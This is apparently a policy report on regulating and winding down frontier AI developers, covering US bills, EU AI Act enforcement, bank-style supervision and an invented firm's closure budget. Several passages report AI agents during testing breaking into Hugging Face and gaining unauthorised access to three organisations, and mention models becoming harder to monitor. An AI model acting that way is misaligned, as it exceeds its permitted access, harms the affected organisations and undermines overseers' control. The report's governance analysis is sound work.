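In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law's duties should depend on the size of the company rather than on how it trained any one model. One reason is that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also hard to count, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed runs that the developer restarted, or the computing used to make artificial training data.

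A company's spending is easier to track and changes less quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law that applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a law could cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets, poor vetting of staff, or several weaker models that become dangerous when they work together.

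This approach would also help with a group that spans several countries, because a supervisor would not need to work out which subsidiary trained which version of a model before the duties applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow the target to be a closely related group of companies where necessary.

The obvious objection is that a group can reorganise. Their own sample wording applies to "an individual or entity" and does not add affiliates together, so two sister companies that each spent $600 million would both escape. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this:

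- Veil piercing makes owners liable for a company's debts when they have abused its separate status.
- Substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats closely connected firms as one employer.
- Common control tests in banking law count companies under the same controlling owner together.

They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be easy to spot.

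Veil piercing and consolidation would be of little use to a supervisor, because they require a court to examine the facts of a particular abuse or bankruptcy, and a foreign court need not agree with the result. A common control test, such as SB 53's affiliate clause, applies from the first day and requires no proof of bad faith. If a statute includes such a test, the objection loses most of its force against groups with a common owner, though it remains for independent companies that divide the work by contract.

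Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers too small to meet the threshold. They accept that regulating large companies would not be enough then, but think it would still be necessary.

### What the US proposals would add

On 4 December 2026, Congress had before it three major proposals for frontier developers, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

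The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July version would have barred states from adding certain new duties. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that keeps more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that there was still no bill text a week later.

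Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

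These powers could stop a model or, at most, a company's AI development. The published descriptions of the three proposals include no power to replace a developer's managers, run its business or liquidate it. If an order under one of them made a developer insolvent, an ordinary bankruptcy court would take over, and the Commerce Department would have no evident role in deciding who bought the weights.

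The separate AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit, covering only systems that an operator offers to others. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

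*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, deals with internal use more directly. It would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. An order to do so would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, following the Federal Reserve's approach to supervising the largest banks. The blueprint includes no equivalent of the powers authorities use when such a bank fails, and no rule for adding affiliates together.

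According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and other federal agencies could not suspend it.

Some less prominent proposals come closer to shutting down a company. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, and a company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years, and would allow orders to split up companies that abuse their market power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters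 for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how it would apply to particular corporate structures. The 2025 federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined asks officials for oversight options "including potential nationalization" (congress.wiki), but that request does not give them the power to nationalise anything.

### Duties that end too early

Thresholds based on recent revenue or spending are a particular problem in a wind-down, because a developer can fall below them while it still has its model weights. For example, a developer with no richer affiliates might stop training in March 2027 and close its service in June, having earned $200 million and spent less than $1 billion on research that year. It could then be below the thresholds in 2028 and still have the weights.

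From January 2028 the company would no longer be a large developer under SB 53, because its revenue in the previous year was under $500 million. It would keep only the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. If it planned no big research spending for 2028, it would also be outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. By April it would have gone a year without training anything, so ARI's blueprint would no longer cover it either. Its model would be as capable as before, with fewer people left to guard it.

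SB 53 might never cover a company that buys finished weights from a liquidator, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model. Lawmakers could fix both problems by keeping the developer's duties in force until it has accounted for every copy of the weights, and by extending those duties to anyone who acquires the weights.

### Example Group under each link

Suppose Example Group earns well over $500 million a year, trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has customers in California and New York. Several authorities could then act on the same model, and their demands might conflict. Anthropic faced something close to this in June 2026. It agreed to share its Mythos model with the European Commission after months of EU requests, and it also suspended access to Mythos that month to comply with a US Commerce Department directive.

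The copy in the Emirates is the hardest for any foreign authority to deal with. The United States could order the parent to erase it, and the parent could pass on the instruction, but the site belongs to a local owner outside the group, who might refuse to let anyone in if the parent owed rent.

| Link | Who could act | Overlap or conflict | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation | Delaware, for the parent; Ireland, the UK and Singapore, for their own companies | Delaware could close the parent while the three subsidiaries stayed open | No group company in the Emirates whose directors a court there could replace |
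| Local establishment | Irish, British and Singaporean regulators | Each might protect local staff and customers before the rest of the group | The UK company has researchers but no cash to pay a fine or fund a wind-down |
| Sales to local users | The European Commission; California and New York | The Commission could demand access to a model that the US had restricted | The link weakens once sales stop, though the copies remain |
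| Computers on the territory | US authorities in Texas; the Emirates; the countries where the cloud companies keep the eight serving copies | The Emirates could keep a copy running after the US had ordered the parent to erase it | A country may have police powers over a server but no AI law; nobody may know where the two backups are |
| Nationality of people with access | The US Commerce Department | A ban on foreign access could lock out British researchers whom the wind-down needs | No protection against misuse by people who are allowed access |
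| Origin of the technology | The US Commerce Department | US rules could follow the Texas-trained weights into countries with their own rules | Little practical force against a holder with no people, money or business within US reach |

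## Getting information and inspecting across borders

Most of what an authority needs to know about a developer is in the developer's own files, which are often in another country. The EU has a detailed written procedure for obtaining these files, which it began to use in August 2026. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, runs the procedure.

### The EU's procedure

In the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 91 deals with requests for information, Article 92 with model evaluations, Article 93 with corrective measures and Article 101 with fines.

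| Step | What triggers it | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance; it doesn't have to suspect a breach | Demand the technical documents the Act requires, and anything else the check needs |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel | Test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so |
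| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate; before it can ask for new safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised serious concern | Tell the provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the Act, refused one of the demands above or gave misleading answers, intentionally or through negligence | Fine it up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

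The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and uses these powers only when talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A formal request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The provider or its authorised representative must answer. In a liquidation, this duty would presumably pass to the liquidator, because the Act places it on whoever the law authorises to represent the company.

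Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, evaluators can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and any access the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning which tests its model faces, but a security team also relies on logs to notice someone copying the weights. The order can go only as far as the evaluation requires, so a careful order could leave logging of large file transfers on.

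The Commission has no matching power to enter a building to examine a model. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Even then, its inspectors can insist on entry only inside the EU. To visit Example Group's servers in Texas, they would need the company to cooperate and the US government to at least tolerate the visit.

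Inspectors who enter a building may still not get the records they need. In December 2025 the European Commission made an unannounced inspection of the online retailer Temu in Ireland, under a law on foreign subsidies. Its preliminary view is that Temu failed to hand over information about its management and IT systems, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

These powers would provide only some of the information needed for a wind-down. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, so the Commission could reasonably ask where every copy of the model is. It would have a weaker case for asking which subsidiary holds the cash or which lender has a claim on it, since neither bears much on compliance with the Act.

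### What a provider risks by refusing

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 sets the same ceiling of 3% of turnover for refusing information or access as for other breaches, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for these refusals.

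If a provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings.

EU countries collect unpaid fines at the Commission's request, so they need property to seize. Example Group's parent has no office in Europe, but it owns the shares in its Irish subsidiary. A court could probably seize those shares and any money the subsidiary owes it. A developer with no property in the EU could ignore the fine, but it would risk losing its European customers. The cloud companies that sell its model have property in Europe and would probably stop offering the model if the Commission banned it.

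That threat weakens once the developer has closed its service. The ceiling on the fine may also fall to €15 million once the company has gone a full year without revenue, although in a cartel case the Court of Justice let the Commission use an earlier, normal year. A liquidator would treat the fine as another debt, and in an American liquidation penalties generally rank behind ordinary creditors. The Commission therefore has the most leverage while the developer is still trading, so that is when it should ask where the copies are.

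### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She wrote about the requests that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

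A Commission spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq reports that all of these were about copyright and training data, and that a separate set was about safety. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had questioned roughly ten developers of the most advanced models about safety and roughly twenty companies about copyright and training data. Her figures fit the total better because they add up to about 30. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

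The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the training data summary the Act requires nor joined the informal talks. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may decline to answer a simple request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems, but Article 91 contains no such exception for models.

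The AI Office then asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. It also asked Anthropic about similar incidents that the company had disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the reports did not give it a full picture. "Sometimes we find out from the press," she said, in remarks that DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* printed in Portuguese. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

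Virkkunen said the Commission had sent its follow-up questions the previous Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October, which conflicts with Virkkunen's account unless there was an earlier round.

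Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was still its position on 6 December.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accepted that argument, it would narrow the gap in the rules on internal models.

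A quick result is unlikely. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

Virkkunen's admission points to a problem that fines can't solve, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. The AI Office has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which helps only if an employee has noticed something. According to Uuk, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders asking for staff and tools to check developers' claims directly, including claims about how much computing they use and how their models score in tests.

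Other authorities are asking about the same events. Britain's data protection regulator questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, and Virkkunen said several US states were investigating. Each authority gets its own answers and may not be allowed to share them with the others.

### How bank supervisors share information

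Supervisors of large international banks have standing arrangements for sharing information and inspecting across borders. While a bank is healthy, its supervisors meet in a supervisory college. The home supervisor chairs it, and supervisors from the host countries compare their assessments of the bank and plan joint work. Supervisors from the countries where the bank does most of its business often form a smaller core group.

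EU law requires supervisory colleges for banking groups that operate in several member countries. The supervisors in a college have to try to agree on how much capital the group needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle some disputes. Colleges that include countries outside the EU depend mostly on the Basel Committee's guidance and on memoranda of understanding, which no court will enforce.

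A crisis management group prepares for a bank's failure. Under the FSB's standard, the home authority and main host authorities of each of the world's largest banks should maintain one. The group includes supervisors, resolution authorities, central banks, finance ministries and deposit guarantee bodies. The members review the plan for winding the bank down and sign an agreement on what information they will share, and with whom, in normal times and in a crisis. These agreements are usually not legally binding, and each authority can use only the powers its own country gives it.

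Officials need a legal basis to share a bank's confidential information, and in many countries those who send it abroad without one commit a crime. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) therefore asks each country to pass a law that permits sharing with foreign authorities that need it. EU supervisors can make exchange agreements with authorities outside the EU only if those authorities have secrecy rules at least as strict as the EU's.

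A host country with a seat in the group gets information but no veto. Swiss and foreign authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Some countries have no seat at all, because a bank's local branch may be vital to a small economy but too small a part of the bank's business for that country's supervisor to join.

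### What an AI version would need

The United States does not yet have a federal regulator for frontier developers. As the home authority, such a regulator would be the obvious choice to lead a college for Example Group, because the parent in the United States makes most decisions about the models. The European Commission could chair meetings in the meantime, and might know more about the models than anyone else. But it couldn't direct the parent, so a college under its leadership would be useful for sharing information but much less useful in a crisis.

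Members would also need a shared list of companies, sites, copies of the weights, contracts and cash. The lead authority could get the full list from the parent, and each host could check the part on its own territory. The Emirates, for example, could confirm what is at the training site there, and the countries with cloud data centres could check the eight serving copies. A thief who obtained the full list would know where every copy of the weights is, so it would be safer for the lead authority to hold the full list and for each host to see only its own entries and a summary of the rest.

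Confidentiality rules would have to guard against leaks to competitors more strictly than bank rules do. A bank supervisor rarely gains much by leaking a foreign bank's loan book, but several countries that would join an AI college have their own developers, and a leaked training method could save those developers years of work. Members would need laws that limit the use of shared information to safety and wind-down planning, with criminal penalties for passing it to a competitor. Without such laws, the parent would probably tell the college as little as it could.

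Finally, members should have to warn each other before acting. If the United States ordered Example Group's parent to shut down its model, a hospital in another country could, on the same day, lose a service it depended on. Even a few hours' notice would let that country's officials arrange a backup. According to Kommersant's *Еврокомиссар по технологиям Вирккунен*, Virkkunen said the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, which the United States soon lifted, showed that Europe had to be ready for such decisions.

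This duty would need an exception for cases where a leaked warning could give an insider time to copy the weights before the order arrives. In those cases, the authority could secure the existing copies first and tell the other members immediately afterwards.

### What exists now

The closest existing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of government AI safety institutes. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and they are developing common methods for testing models and documenting the results, according to Christoph. The network cannot compel a developer to do anything, and a member institute would still need a power in its own country's law or the developer's consent to pass on the developer's confidential data. The network could still help a college by making one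 country's test results usable in another.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and even if the G20 adopted it, the group's declarations are political promises. It could not compel companies or authorise anyone to share companies' secrets unless governments followed it with a treaty or national laws. A common rule on reporting incidents would be the most useful part for supervisors, because officials would first learn of fewer incidents from the news.

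Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and the civil society letter urges the EU to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has no power over banks. The FSB sets standards that its members agree to put into national law, and doing so took years even after a financial crisis had shown why the standards were needed.

### Secrets, staff and export rules

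Developers can object that weights and source code are their most valuable trade secrets. The Commission's July regulation partly addresses this by requiring outside experts to keep what they see confidential. The Commission must check the experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and it also considers any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the past year. If the case leads to proceedings, the Commission must protect business secrets in its file. These rules protect documents reasonably well, but it would be safer for experts to examine weights on the developer's own machines, so that there is no new copy to steal.

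National security is harder to deal with, because a government that uses a model for intelligence work may not want foreign officials to study it. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, but the same underlying model may also serve the public. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty. One answer is "managed access", which lets a country cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. An AI inspector could likewise test the public version of a model without seeing the version that an intelligence agency has adapted. This would not settle the political dispute over the EU's technology laws, which President Trump accuses the EU of using against American companies. Bloomberg expects that formal investigations could increase the tension.

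The AI Office may also have too few people. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are scarce. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But people who know frontier models well have often worked for a developer recently, which may disqualify them from an evaluation. If authorities accepted each other's tests, the same experts could cover more models.

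Export rules could block an inspection. If US law controls a model's weights, showing them to a European inspector may count as an export that needs a licence. The developer could then risk US penalties by allowing the inspection, even though the EU could fine it for refusing. Inspectors could test the model through its ordinary interface without seeing the weights, unless the United States had also restricted use of the model.

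An agreement between the two governments could exempt named inspectors from the licence requirement. Or an American agency could run the tests and send the results to the European Commission, which would then have to trust the account of a government that has an interest in the company. Either arrangement would have to be in place before a developer failed, because a licence can take weeks and an insolvent company may not be able to pay its staff and guard its servers for that long.

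## Testing whether the developer could be wound down

A supervisor that knew exactly how a developer was structured and could inspect every part of it still wouldn't know whether a wind-down would work. The engineers might leave, a cloud company might cut off the servers, or the money might be in a subsidiary in a country whose government won't release it. Bank authorities look for such problems in advance by assessing each large bank's resolvability, or how far they could close or restructure it without serious public harm or a government bailout.

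Under the FSB's standard, a bank is resolvable if its resolution would be both feasible and credible. Resolution is feasible if the authorities have the legal powers and the practical ability to keep essential functions going. It is credible if using those powers would not do unacceptable damage to the economy. A plan can be feasible without being credible. For example, a regulator might be able to switch off an AI model but be unwilling to because thousands of clinics rely on it.

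### How authorities test banks

The home authority leads the assessment of a global bank, and host authorities contribute their views of the local subsidiaries through the bank's crisis management group. The authorities work out which strategies are feasible, estimate the effects in each country, and set deadlines for removing obstacles. The assessment relies on judgement and has no set pass mark. The FSB also wants authorities to have the power to make a bank change its structure while it is still healthy.

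The Bank of England expects large British banks to show that in a resolution they would have enough financial resources, could keep doing business, and could coordinate with the authorities and markets. Its 2026–27 assessment includes timed tests, set out in a letter to banks' finance chiefs, *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (Smith, 2026). A bank must show it can produce details of its financial contracts within 48 hours. It has two weeks to rank its restructuring options and four more to write a detailed plan for the one the Bank of England picks. It then has one week to draft a transitional services agreement, a contract under which the parts of a divided group keep working for each other. Banks must assume their reputation is already damaged, and should consider staff shortages and IT failures. The Bank of England will publish its findings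 in June 2027.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, requires the largest banking groups to write their own resolution plans, known as living wills. Each plan must explain how the group could be resolved quickly and in an orderly way under ordinary bankruptcy law. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, review the plans. They can order changes and ultimately break up a group that doesn't fix a failing plan. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest groups, according to *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), a speech by the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. Under the FSB's standard, by contrast, the authorities are responsible for the resolution plan and the bank for supplying the information.

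### What has to keep running

The FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) gives authorities a three-step test for deciding which of a bank's activities are critical. They ask how much outsiders would be harmed if the activity suddenly stopped, how quickly other providers could take over, and whether the bank's market share is large enough for its failure to matter. An activity that customers can replace quickly and cheaply is not critical.

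If a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent referrals, losing it would start to cause harm within a day. Other developers sell models that could probably do the job, but the hospital would have to connect one to its systems, check its accuracy on local patients and perhaps get a regulator's approval. If that takes three months, the hospital would have no substitute in the meantime. Other developers may also lack the chips to take on all of a large developer's customers at once.

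The bank test would probably miss this hospital. The FSB is concerned with the financial system, so it generally doesn't count an activity as critical if only a few customers would suffer, however badly. An AI supervisor would need a lower threshold, because patients can die without any effect on the wider economy.

Listing critical users would also be harder for an AI developer than for a bank, which knows who its depositors are and what it owes them. A developer may know only a customer's billing address, and a hospital may have bought its referral software from a firm that rents the model through a cloud company. The developer could ask customers and resellers to declare critical uses, but it would have to check the answers, because customers might exaggerate to get better treatment in a wind-down.

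Critical services depend in turn on work that customers never see, such as running the IT systems. The FSB's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) describes three ways of organising this work:

- The operating company does it. An authority that controls the company can keep the work going, but other parts of the group may struggle to separate from it.
- A dedicated service company in the group does it. This makes a break-up easier, but the service company needs its own money, and may be in a country whose courts won't enforce the home authority's orders.
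- An outside supplier does it. The contracts are usually clearer, but the authority has little power over the supplier.

Example Group relies mainly on its parent and its cloud suppliers. The FSB wants banks' key service contracts to be transferable to a buyer and to bar suppliers from terminating merely because resolution has begun. It also accepts that suppliers may be unlikely to leave if they are confident of being paid. The same is probably true of cloud companies, so cash reserves could protect the service as effectively as any contract clause.

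### Loss-absorbing debt

Authorities also require the largest banks to have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion, deposits of $82 billion and long-term debt of $10 billion, which leaves $8 billion for shareholders. It then loses $10 billion. In a procedure called a bail-in, the authority cancels the shares, which absorbs $8 billion of the loss, and writes off $2 billion of the debt. It turns the other $8 billion of debt into new shares. The bank now has assets of $90 billion, the same deposits and $8 billion of new equity. Its former lenders own it, and the depositors have lost nothing.

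A bail-in, which turns old debt into shares, would help an AI developer less than it helps a bank. It can repair a bank that has made one large loss and can earn money again. A developer that spends more on serving its model than customers pay would keep losing money under its new owners. A bail-in also brings in no cash for next month's computing bill. A developer that is closing needs a reserve of money that nobody else has a claim on.

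### One entry point or several

The location of a bank's loss-absorbing debt helps determine how authorities would take over the group. The FSB's other 2013 guidance paper, on resolution strategies, describes two basic approaches.

With a single point of entry, the home authority takes over only the top company, whose shareholders and lenders absorb the losses of the whole group. The subsidiaries stay open. This suits a group that manages its money and operations centrally. With multiple points of entry, two or more authorities take over different parts, and the group probably breaks up. This suits a group whose subsidiaries have their own funding and systems. Authorities can also combine the approaches, for instance by using one entry point per region.

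A single point of entry works only if host authorities trust the home authority and believe the parent will send their local subsidiary enough money. Otherwise, they may ring-fence the subsidiary's assets, which leaves less for the rest of the group. The FSB therefore wants authorities to agree in advance on the conditions under which hosts would refrain from ring-fencing.

Neither approach fits Example Group well. The group is integrated, with the parent training the models and signing the computing contracts, so an Irish authority that took over the Irish subsidiary would get a customer list and $0.9 billion but no computers to run the model on. This favours a single entry at the parent. But in the bank version the parent sends money to its subsidiaries, whereas Example Group's parent would need Ireland and Singapore to let the subsidiaries send money to it. Those governments would be giving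 up cash in exchange for a promise to keep serving local customers, so they would have more reason to refuse than governments that host a bank's subsidiaries.

Separate entry points could work if the Irish company already had a licence to run the model, its own cloud contract and a few engineers. But the company would then have its own right to hold the weights, so the authorities would have to monitor one more holder.

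No American authority has the power to take over an AI developer the way regulators can take over a bank. For now, winding down a developer through its parent company alone would mean that the parent filed for bankruptcy or closed voluntarily.

### Six tests for an AI developer

The bank standards have no equivalent of securing model weights, but most of the rest can be adapted:

| Test | Evidence of a pass | Sign of failure |
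| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer can list its critical services | A dated list of the users who depend on each service and how long they need to switch | The list shows products without users, or omits customers who buy through cloud companies |
| Each critical service can run apart from the group | A trial in which a small team runs the service without the group's other systems | The service stops because its login system belongs to another part of the group |
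| The developer can count its weights and lock them | A drill in which staff match the inventory to storage bills and block access to chosen copies | A cloud company has a copy that the inventory lacks |
| Key staff and cloud contracts would survive insolvency | Retention agreements with money behind them; contracts that continue after a filing and can pass to a buyer | The only two people with the encryption keys could leave at short notice |
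| Cash is where the costs are | A monthly forecast for each company, matched to cash that no lender has a claim on | The group has enough in total, but one subsidiary would miss its payroll |
| The authorities have agreed who leads | A signed agreement and a recent joint exercise | Two authorities each expect to give the first order |

A supervisor could set deadlines like the Bank of England's. The developer might have 48 hours to produce every computing contract and a week to draft a transitional services agreement between the parent and the Irish subsidiary. The developer should be able to lock its weights within hours, because a departing employee could copy them overnight.

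The drills also have risks. Locking a copy that is serving customers could cause the interruption that the plan should prevent, so it would be safer to test one site at a time and keep a spare running. A trial of a separate service may need an extra copy of the weights, which staff would have to erase afterwards.

Example Group would fail at least two of these tests today, because its UK subsidiary has no cash for its payroll and the United States has no regulator that could sign an agreement. It would fail a third if its inventory left out the copies at cloud companies.

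Even a developer that passed all six tests might not be resolvable in the FSB's full sense, because most of them concern feasibility rather than credibility. If the list of critical services showed that hundreds of hospitals needed a year to switch, a nine-month closure could be feasible but not credible.

### Example Group's nine-month reserve

Suppose Example Group has to close within nine months. Over the first six months it moves its customers to other suppliers, and its serving costs fall in equal steps. It spends the last three months settling claims and disposing of the remaining copies. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes no revenue.

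| Cost | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving the model | $600m in the first month, then $500m, $400m, $300m, $200m and $100m (600 × 3.5) | $2,100m |
| Staff who stay | 40% of a $120m monthly payroll, for nine months | $432m |
| Security | $30m a month, for nine months | $270m |
| Advisers | A fixed sum for lawyers, accountants and administrators | $200m |
| Reserve needed | | $3,002m, or about $3.0bn |

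Only $2.5 billion of Example Group's $6.0 billion of cash is free of lenders' claims, so it is $0.5 billion short. If the group paid its advisers evenly over the nine months, the money would run out around the end of the fifth month, leaving the guards unpaid and some customers still waiting to move.

If Ireland and Singapore ring-fence their subsidiaries' cash, the parent has only $1.0 billion and lacks $2.0 billion. It would spend $678 million in the first month, excluding advisers' fees, and run out of cash during the second.

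Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption | Reserve needed | With all $2.5bn of unpledged cash | With only the parent's $1.0bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $3.0bn | $0.5bn short | $2.0bn short |
| The serving bill stays at $600m for all six months | $4.5bn | $2.0bn short | $3.5bn short |
| Customers leave over nine months | $3.9bn | $1.4bn short | $2.9bn short |
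| Customers leave over three months | $2.1bn | $0.4bn spare | $1.1bn short |
| 60% of the payroll stays | $3.2bn | $0.7bn short | $2.2bn short |
| Security costs double | $3.3bn | $0.8bn short | $2.3bn short |
| Only critical users stay, at $60m a month for six months | $1.3bn | $1.2bn spare | $0.3bn short |

The cost of serving the models and access to the subsidiaries' cash affect the gap most. Either could add $1.5 billion to it, while the changes to staff and security add less than $0.3 billion each. A supervisor with little time should therefore read the cloud contracts before questioning the payroll forecast.

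There is a realistic danger that the serving bill won't fall, because developers such as Anthropic have computing contracts they cannot cancel. An American company in bankruptcy can usually drop a whole contract but not part of one, so it would need the supplier to agree to a slightly lower monthly payment.

Serving only critical users is the cheapest option in the table, which is another reason to have a list of those users. But most customers would lose the service on the first day, and the supplier would have to accept an immediate 90% cut to its bill. Even then, the parent could not pay for everything without help.

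The $0.5 billion gap assumes no revenue, so the actual gap might be smaller. Customers would need to pay only about $84 million a month over the first six months to close it. Many would presumably keep paying until they switched providers, although some would withhold money to recover what they had paid in advance. Ireland and Singapore might also spend ring-fenced cash on serving their own residents, which would reduce the parent's costs.

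On the other hand, the reserve excludes notice pay for departing staff, which would add $72 million for each month of notice. It also excludes retention bonuses for the remaining staff. Doubling their pay would add $432 million, which might be worth it if the developer would otherwise lose the people who can lock the weights.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

Authorities should have more time to act when an AI developer is failing than when a bank is, because the developer has no depositors who can withdraw their money in an afternoon. Computing bills arrive on a schedule, and a regulator that receives a monthly cash forecast could see a shortfall months ahead. But a sudden loss of confidence could cause the staff to leave, and a rival could hire a whole team within days.

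Banks have better access to emergency money than AI developers, because a central bank can lend to a bank in resolution against its loans and bonds. Even so, funding remains one of the weaker parts of banks' resolution planning, according to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026). An AI developer has no central bank to borrow from, and its model weights would make poor security for a loan, because a lender that seized them would have to guard them and might not be allowed to sell them.

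The weights also lose value quickly, because a model loses buyers as competitors release better models. A failed bank's mortgages, by contrast, keep bringing in payments. If Example Group's model would sell for $2 billion at the start of the wind-down and its price halved every six months, it would be worth about $0.7 billion at the end. A plan that depends on selling the model to pay for the last months would probably fail.

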